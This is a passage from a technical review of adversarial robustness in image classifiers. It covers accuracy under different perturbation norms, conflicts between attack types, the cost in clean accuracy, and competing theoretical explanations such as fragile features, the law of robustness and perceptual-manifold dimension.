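Accuracy falls gradually as perturbations grow beyond the training limit. The ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues trained at 4/255 had 75.9% accuracy on clean images, 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Each increase lowered accuracy by slightly more than the one before. Fine-tuning at 8/255 recovered a little of the lost accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

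Changing the norm can have a larger effect, because it changes the shape of the perturbation. Singh and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained networks with an ℓ2 limit of 2 and an ℓ1 limit (on the sum of the changes) of 75. Both limits are smaller than a full ℓ∞ perturbation measured in the same norm, but they let the attacker concentrate the change. The ℓ2 limit allows 400 colour values to change by a tenth of their range each, over six times the ℓ∞ limit, and the ℓ1 limit allows 25 black pixels to turn white.

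| Network, trained only on ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with patches | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 47.86% | 23.91% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |
| AdvXL | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

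The convolutional stem changed accuracy by less than one point under the ℓ∞ attack but by about ten under each of the others. Two networks can therefore score almost the same on RobustBench and differ greatly under an attack they were not trained on. Singh and colleagues do not establish why the stem matters more under the other attacks.

AdvXL has the highest accuracy in every column. Some of its lead under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks may come from image size, because its training ended at 336 pixels and a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 limit is weaker when spread over a larger image. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L rose from 47.0% to 56.2% under ℓ2 attacks when they raised only the test resolution, from 224 to 320 pixels. AdvXL's accuracy is still 14 points higher than that.

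These accuracies also overstate how accurate a network would be if the attacker could choose the norm separately for each image. AdvXL's accuracy would then be at most 46.7%, its ℓ1 accuracy, and it would be as low as 20% if the three attacks caused errors on entirely different images.

### Conflicts between perturbation types

Training on several norms at once is meant to make a model robust to all of them, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved for a simple statistical problem that robustness to one type of perturbation can conflict with robustness to another.

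Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong input and 10,000 weak inputs. The strong input equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak input has a mean of 0.04 times the class and a standard deviation of 1. One classifier uses the sign of the strong input, and another uses the sign of the weak inputs' sum.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.08 | ℓ1 attack, ε = 2 |
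|---|---|---|---|
| Strong input | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak inputs | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The ℓ∞ attack shifts every weak input slightly, which is enough to reverse the sign of their sum, but it can't change the sign of the strong input. The ℓ1 attack can use its entire perturbation limit to flip the strong input, and would barely affect the sum of the weak inputs.

No other combination avoids this problem. If one attack lowers all the weak inputs of class +1 examples by 0.08 and another flips the strong input of class −1 examples, the two sets of perturbed examples have exactly the same distribution. A classifier therefore loses on one set whatever accuracy it gains on the other, so its accuracy under the worse of the two attacks cannot exceed 50%.

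Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar conflict between ℓ∞ perturbations and spatial changes such as rotations. Since natural images may not behave like either toy problem, Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using either all the attacks on each image or only the most damaging one. None of these networks was as robust as a network trained for a single attack type. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 together gave only about 50% accuracy under attack, partly because of gradient masking.

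Some of that loss came from the training method. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into one that computes a move under each norm at every step and keeps the one that raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, the resulting network had roughly 48%, 64% and 53% accuracy under the separate attacks. It classified 47.0% of images correctly under all three, compared with 40.6% for the best earlier approach. This worst-case accuracy was only about a point below the ℓ∞ figure, which suggests that the conflict at these limits is much milder than in the toy problem.

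Defended models do worse in wider tests. According to Talluri, MultiRobustBench (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because attacks can push a network's accuracy well below chance, even to 0%, and the result depends heavily on how strong the strongest attacks are.

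### Fog, noise and generated images

Some changes to an image involve no attacker. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks had accuracies of 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, unlike the fine-grained patterns that PGD produces.

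Adversarial training helped on average across all the corruption types in the same benchmark, including noise and blur. The ordinary network had 73.46% accuracy, while three ℓ∞-trained WideResNets had 76.78% to 82.82% and one trained on ℓ2 attacks had 88.23%. This benefit does not clearly extend to ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had 39.48% accuracy and an adversarially trained network twice as wide had 36.09%.

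*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) dropped the perturbation limit. It used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet networks gave different labels with high confidence, such as lion and race car. The study used four networks in all, including the robust Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture.

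Each of the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average is fixed at 50%, because exactly one of the two networks must match any given answer, so the more informative result is that none of the four did noticeably better than the rest.

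A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These networks had learned something that people also use, but Reznik and colleagues found that all of them agreed with participants less than participants agreed with one another.

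## Why the gains are limited: competing explanations

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unattacked images, and even the best networks misclassify many attacked ones. Researchers have blamed a conflict within the data, fragile features, too few parameters and the geometry of what a network recognises. Whether better smoothness penalties would help depends on which explanation is right.

### The cost in clean accuracy

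Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* supplies this comparison for 186 robust models listed on RobustBench, pairing 184 of them with ordinary networks by architecture. Nearly all of the robust models are less accurate on clean images.

| Dataset and limit | Average gap, all pairs | Average gap, exact matches | Exact matches |
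|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 41 of 96 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 9 of 20 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 10 of 38 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 30 of 30 |

Where no published accuracy existed for an ordinary network of the right architecture, the benchmark used a related network as a proxy. This seems to inflate the CIFAR-100 gap. One WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy appears as 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies that the proxy has 95.34%. That is the accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap less than six points. The 14-point average for exact matches is safer, although it comes from only ten models. (The tables are also more reliable than the figure captions.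 One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, but the ten most robust average 93.65%.)

These averages include models from as early as 2018, and the loss of clean accuracy has since shrunk. Robust CIFAR-10 models from 2020 average 84.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2023 average 93.16%. The current RobustBench leader reaches 93.68%, about one point less than the undefended WideResNet-28-10 in the same table, but the leader is ten times as large and was trained with synthetic images. Its accuracy falls another 20 points under attack.

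### A conflict within the data

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable. They analysed a two-class problem like the one in which robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks conflicted. It has one strong input, which indicates the correct class 95% of the time, and many weak ones. An ℓ∞ attack can again make the weak inputs look like those of the other class, but it cannot flip the strong one.

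The limit on robust accuracy depends on two rates. Let A be how often a classifier goes against both kinds of input when they agree, and B how often it follows the strong input when they disagree. On clean data, either choice is a mistake:

clean error = 0.95A + 0.05B

Under attack the weak inputs point to the wrong class. The strong input is still right 95% of the time, and the classifier is then correct only if it follows it. In the other 5% of cases, it has to go against both:

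robust accuracy = 0.95B + 0.05A

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a clean error of 0.01, so B can be at most 0.2 and robust accuracy at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 100% it is zero. More data would not raise the limit, because it applies even when the distribution is known exactly.

Tsipras and colleagues also measured a trade-off on real images. On CIFAR-10, a small residual network's clean accuracy fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% with PGD training at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, using clean images for half of each batch raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

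These results show a trade-off for one network and one training set. Later results suggest that much of it comes from the training method. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 trained only on CIFAR-10 has 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. With added real images, the same architecture reaches 91.10% and 65.87%, and with 50 million good synthetic images it reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. If the first network had been at a limit set by the data distribution, more images could not have raised both figures.

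### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues argued that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on standard image datasets, because images from different classes are far apart. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels. An attack that can change each pixel by at most ε can make two such images identical only if they are within 2ε of each other.

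| Dataset | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as dog and bird. For the last two datasets, the researchers left out a few duplicated or very noisy images.)

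They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least 2ε apart. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. On CIFAR-10, an attacked image would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other. These distances also change slowly as the input moves, so the classifier is smooth.

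The proof needs the complete set of possible images in each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. A sample from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 1. In a sample of 50,000, even the closest pair from different classes would differ by more than 4 in at least one of these inputs, although an attack of 0.08 is enough to create the conflict. Yang and colleagues point out that the two classes in that problem overlap and argue that real classes do not, but a finite sample in thousands of dimensions can't show whether they do. Their measurements do rule out the simplest conflict, in which two differently labelled images in the dataset are so close that an attack could make them identical.

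Human performance is better evidence that robust accuracy could rise further, since people could still recognise most of the attacked images that fooled the leading CIFAR-10 model. If a robust classifier exists, the difficulty is learning it from the available images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

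### Combining two networks

Mixed classifiers show that high clean accuracy is compatible with the robustness reached so far. *MixedNUTS* (2024), which pairs a robust network with an accurate one and came third on CIFAR-100, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is about two points more accurate on clean images and one point less robust than a single WideResNet-70-16 of the kind it uses for robustness. On ImageNet, it has 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy.

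MixedNUTS mixes the output probabilities of a robust network and an accurate one, and its success depends on how confident the robust network is. Suppose there are two classes, and the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the accurate one 0.4. An attack makes the accurate network give the correct class a probability of zero. If the robust network still gives that class 90%, the mixture gives it 54% and is right, but at 70% the mixture gives it only 42% and is wrong. On a clean image, the robust network might give the correct class only 40%. If the accurate network gives it 99%, the mixture gives it 64% and corrects the mistake. The robust network should therefore have high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong. MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's logits to increase this difference, without further training of either network.

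The accurate network was pre-trained on a large outside dataset, and the two networks together have about 500 million parameters, so the comparison with a single network isn't entirely fair. Mixing also doesn't help with attacked images that the robust network already gets wrong. It recovers lost clean accuracy but leaves robust accuracy about 25 points below clean accuracy, which suggests that the loss of clean accuracy and the shortfall in robust accuracy are partly separate problems.

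### Predictive but fragile features

Networks may be vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number computed from an image. With labels y = ±1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker lowers y·f(x) as far as the perturbation limit allows. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak inputs are useful but not robustly useful.

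Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalise the use of fragile features. Suppose input a has an average of ±1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.5. Input b has an average of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The two inputs are equally informative, since each average is two standard deviations from zero. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of 4a + 40b and is right 99.8% of the time. If an attacker can shift each input by 0.2, the classifier's accuracy falls to 39%. A classifier that uses only a is right 97.7% of the time on clean data and 94.5% under attack.

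Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use such features on real images.

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the result "cat", even though people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

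In one version, each image got a new label chosen at random. In the other, all images of one class got the same new label, so every dog was labelled a cat, for instance.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed version is the harder test because the visible dog also predicts the label "cat" during training, so a network that relied on what people see would call every dog in the test set a cat. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

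The researchers also built a training set with most of the fragile features removed. For each image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a substantially robust network. When they built the set using an ordinary network instead, the network trained on it had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

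Published responses narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh found that the version with random labels leaks a little information through robust features, so not all of its 63.3% accuracy comes from fragile ones. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and that vulnerability can have causes other than fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the non-transferring examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

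The relabelling results are strong evidence that ordinary networks use fragile features, but they do not show how much clean accuracy a network must lose to become robust. Ilyas and colleagues give an example with fragile features in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier still exists. Robust training finds it, while ordinary training finds a classifier that is accurate but fragile.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

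Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their law is

L ≥ constant × (m/σ) √(nd/p)

where L is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change with ℓ2 distance. The model has p parameters and trains on n examples with d inputs each. The noise in the labels has variance σ², and the training error is below that level by m. Fitting the examples at all takes about n parameters, but fitting them with L near 1 takes about nd. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lower limit on L.

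The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a slowly changing function almost constant over most inputs. Such a function is unlikely to match random labels of 1 and −1. For one fixed function, the chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

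The law assumes isoperimetry, parameters of limited size that affect the output smoothly, and a model that fits noisy labels with error below the noise level. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result by dropping the first two assumptions. The noise assumption still matters because, without noise, a small model might be both smooth and perfectly accurate. Bubeck and Sellke point out that training could avoid the law by stopping once the error reaches the noise level, which would be consistent with the success of early stopping.

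For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that nd is between 1 million and 10 million, assuming the images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150. This is roughly consistent with the networks of Mądry and colleagues, which became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and the choice of dimension largely determines the result. They cite work that puts the dimension of ImageNet at about 40. With 14 million images, nd would then be only 560 million, which is below the one billion parameters of the transformer that later reached 71.0% robust accuracy.

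On CIFAR-10, nd (the number of training images times their dimension) is at most 154 million for the 50,000 original images. The RobustBench leader has 366 million parameters and still misclassifies a quarter of the attacked images. It also trains on synthetic images, which make nd far larger. However, a network that sees most of these images only once or twice may never fit the noise in their labels, and the law would not apply in that case.

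*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which show how little the theorem guarantees at this scale. The leading constant is 1/512, and the number of examples, n, must satisfy nm² ≥ 4,096 log(16/q), where q is the allowed chance of failure. For n = 50,000 and q = 5%, m must be at least 0.69. With labels of 1 and −1, at least 22% of them would have to be randomly flipped. Better constants may be possible, but for now the law is more useful as a guide to how smoothness scales with network size than as a lower limit for any real network. It also concerns ℓ2 distance and training error, not ℓ∞ robustness on test images.

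### The images a network accepts as a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, including ones that look like noise. They call this set the perceptual manifold. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gives the class a probability of 90%.

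They measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ along the main directions of the samples:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

It equals 3 if the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others. The second measure uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower limit when the dimension is high.

| Images assigned to a CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
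|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The difference is very large by either measure, although the often quoted comparison of 3,060 with 20 mixes the two. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class nearly fills the space of possible images, so every image is close to every class. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional sets, and found a clear negative correlation between robustness and dimension across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, some images sampled from the few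 lowest-dimensional sets looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

Much of the correlation may come from the sampling method, and it does not show that high dimension causes vulnerability. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A tiny change to the noise is enough to make an undefended network 90% confident, so the samples remain almost pure noise and their measured dimension stays high. A robust network requires a larger change, which gives the samples more in common. The measured dimension could therefore reflect how far the gradient had to move the noise, which is a measure of robustness. Robust networks also tend to be less confident, at 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, so their samples must move even further to reach 90%.

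High dimension also does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Suppose a network classifies an image as bright if its average colour value is above 0.6. The bright images span all 3,072 dimensions, but an attack at 8/255 can shift the average by only about 0.03, so it cannot change the label of any image with an average above 0.64. The Fast network, one of the 18, also supports this. It has 43.21% robust accuracy, even though its set for the class "frog" has a participation ratio of 3,016, almost as high as an undefended network's.

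In support of a causal link, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance from a random point to an ellipsoid. With D dimensions in total and d in the ellipsoid, the average squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius. In their simulation, it fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. But a squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times the longest ℓ2 change that an attack at 8/255 can make. The toy model shows that dimension affects distance, but the effect is too small to explain real attacks without further assumptions. A direct test would train networks to have lower-dimensional sets by some means other than adversarial training, then measure their robustness. None of the 18 networks had training aimed at reducing this dimension.

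### Whether better smoothness penalties would help

Most of these explanations are compatible. A network that uses thousands of fragile patterns could become confident after small changes in thousands of directions, so fragile features might produce the high dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues measured. The law of robustness is also consistent with the finding that robust learning needs more examples. If the number of examples n grows and the network still fits noisy labels, the number of parameters p has to grow too to keep the same smoothness. The strongest disagreement is over whether the data make a trade-off unavoidable.

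Besides the relative change in outputs, Yang and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD-10 on both training and test images. These results help to separate the predictions of the competing explanations.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Relative change in outputs | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 93.5% | 43.5% |
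| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 88.3% | 43.7% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 8.1 | 78.8% | 52.3% |

The first three networks are about equally smooth by this measure, but the one with the gradient penalty has only half the robust accuracy of the other two. Smoothness alone is not enough because robustness depends on the margin relative to the slope. The penalised network also fails on most of its training images, so a better penalty could improve it considerably. A later gradient penalty came within five points of PGD training on ImageNet.

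With adversarial training, the network is already robust on 93.5% of the training images, so a penalty that only smooths the loss further around those images can add little. To help more, the penalty would have to improve robustness on new images. Dropout did this for TRADES, lowering robust accuracy by 12 percentage points on the training images and raising it by almost four on the test images.

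The fragile-feature explanation gives the clearest reason to expect smoothness penalties to help. In the example with inputs a and b, the classifier needs a weight of 40 to use b, so a penalty on steep slopes would push it towards a. Once the classifier stops using fragile features, its accuracy depends on how informative the robust ones are. If the data force a trade-off, a better penalty could move a network to the best available compromise but not past it. Under the law of robustness, a penalty would smooth a small network only by making it fit noisy labels less closely. On Salvatore and colleagues' account, the class sets need to have fewer dimensions, but a penalty measured at natural images may have little effect on the noise-like inputs that fill them.

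If the main shortage is data, the right penalty can partly make up for it. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues) analyses regularised two-class problems mathematically and finds that, when data are scarce, the type of penalty matters more as perturbations grow. This suggests that better penalties would help most on small datasets and at large perturbation limits. Adversarial weight perturbation fits this pattern, since it helped much less when a network was trained on extra images. However, it smooths the loss with respect to the weights, not the input.
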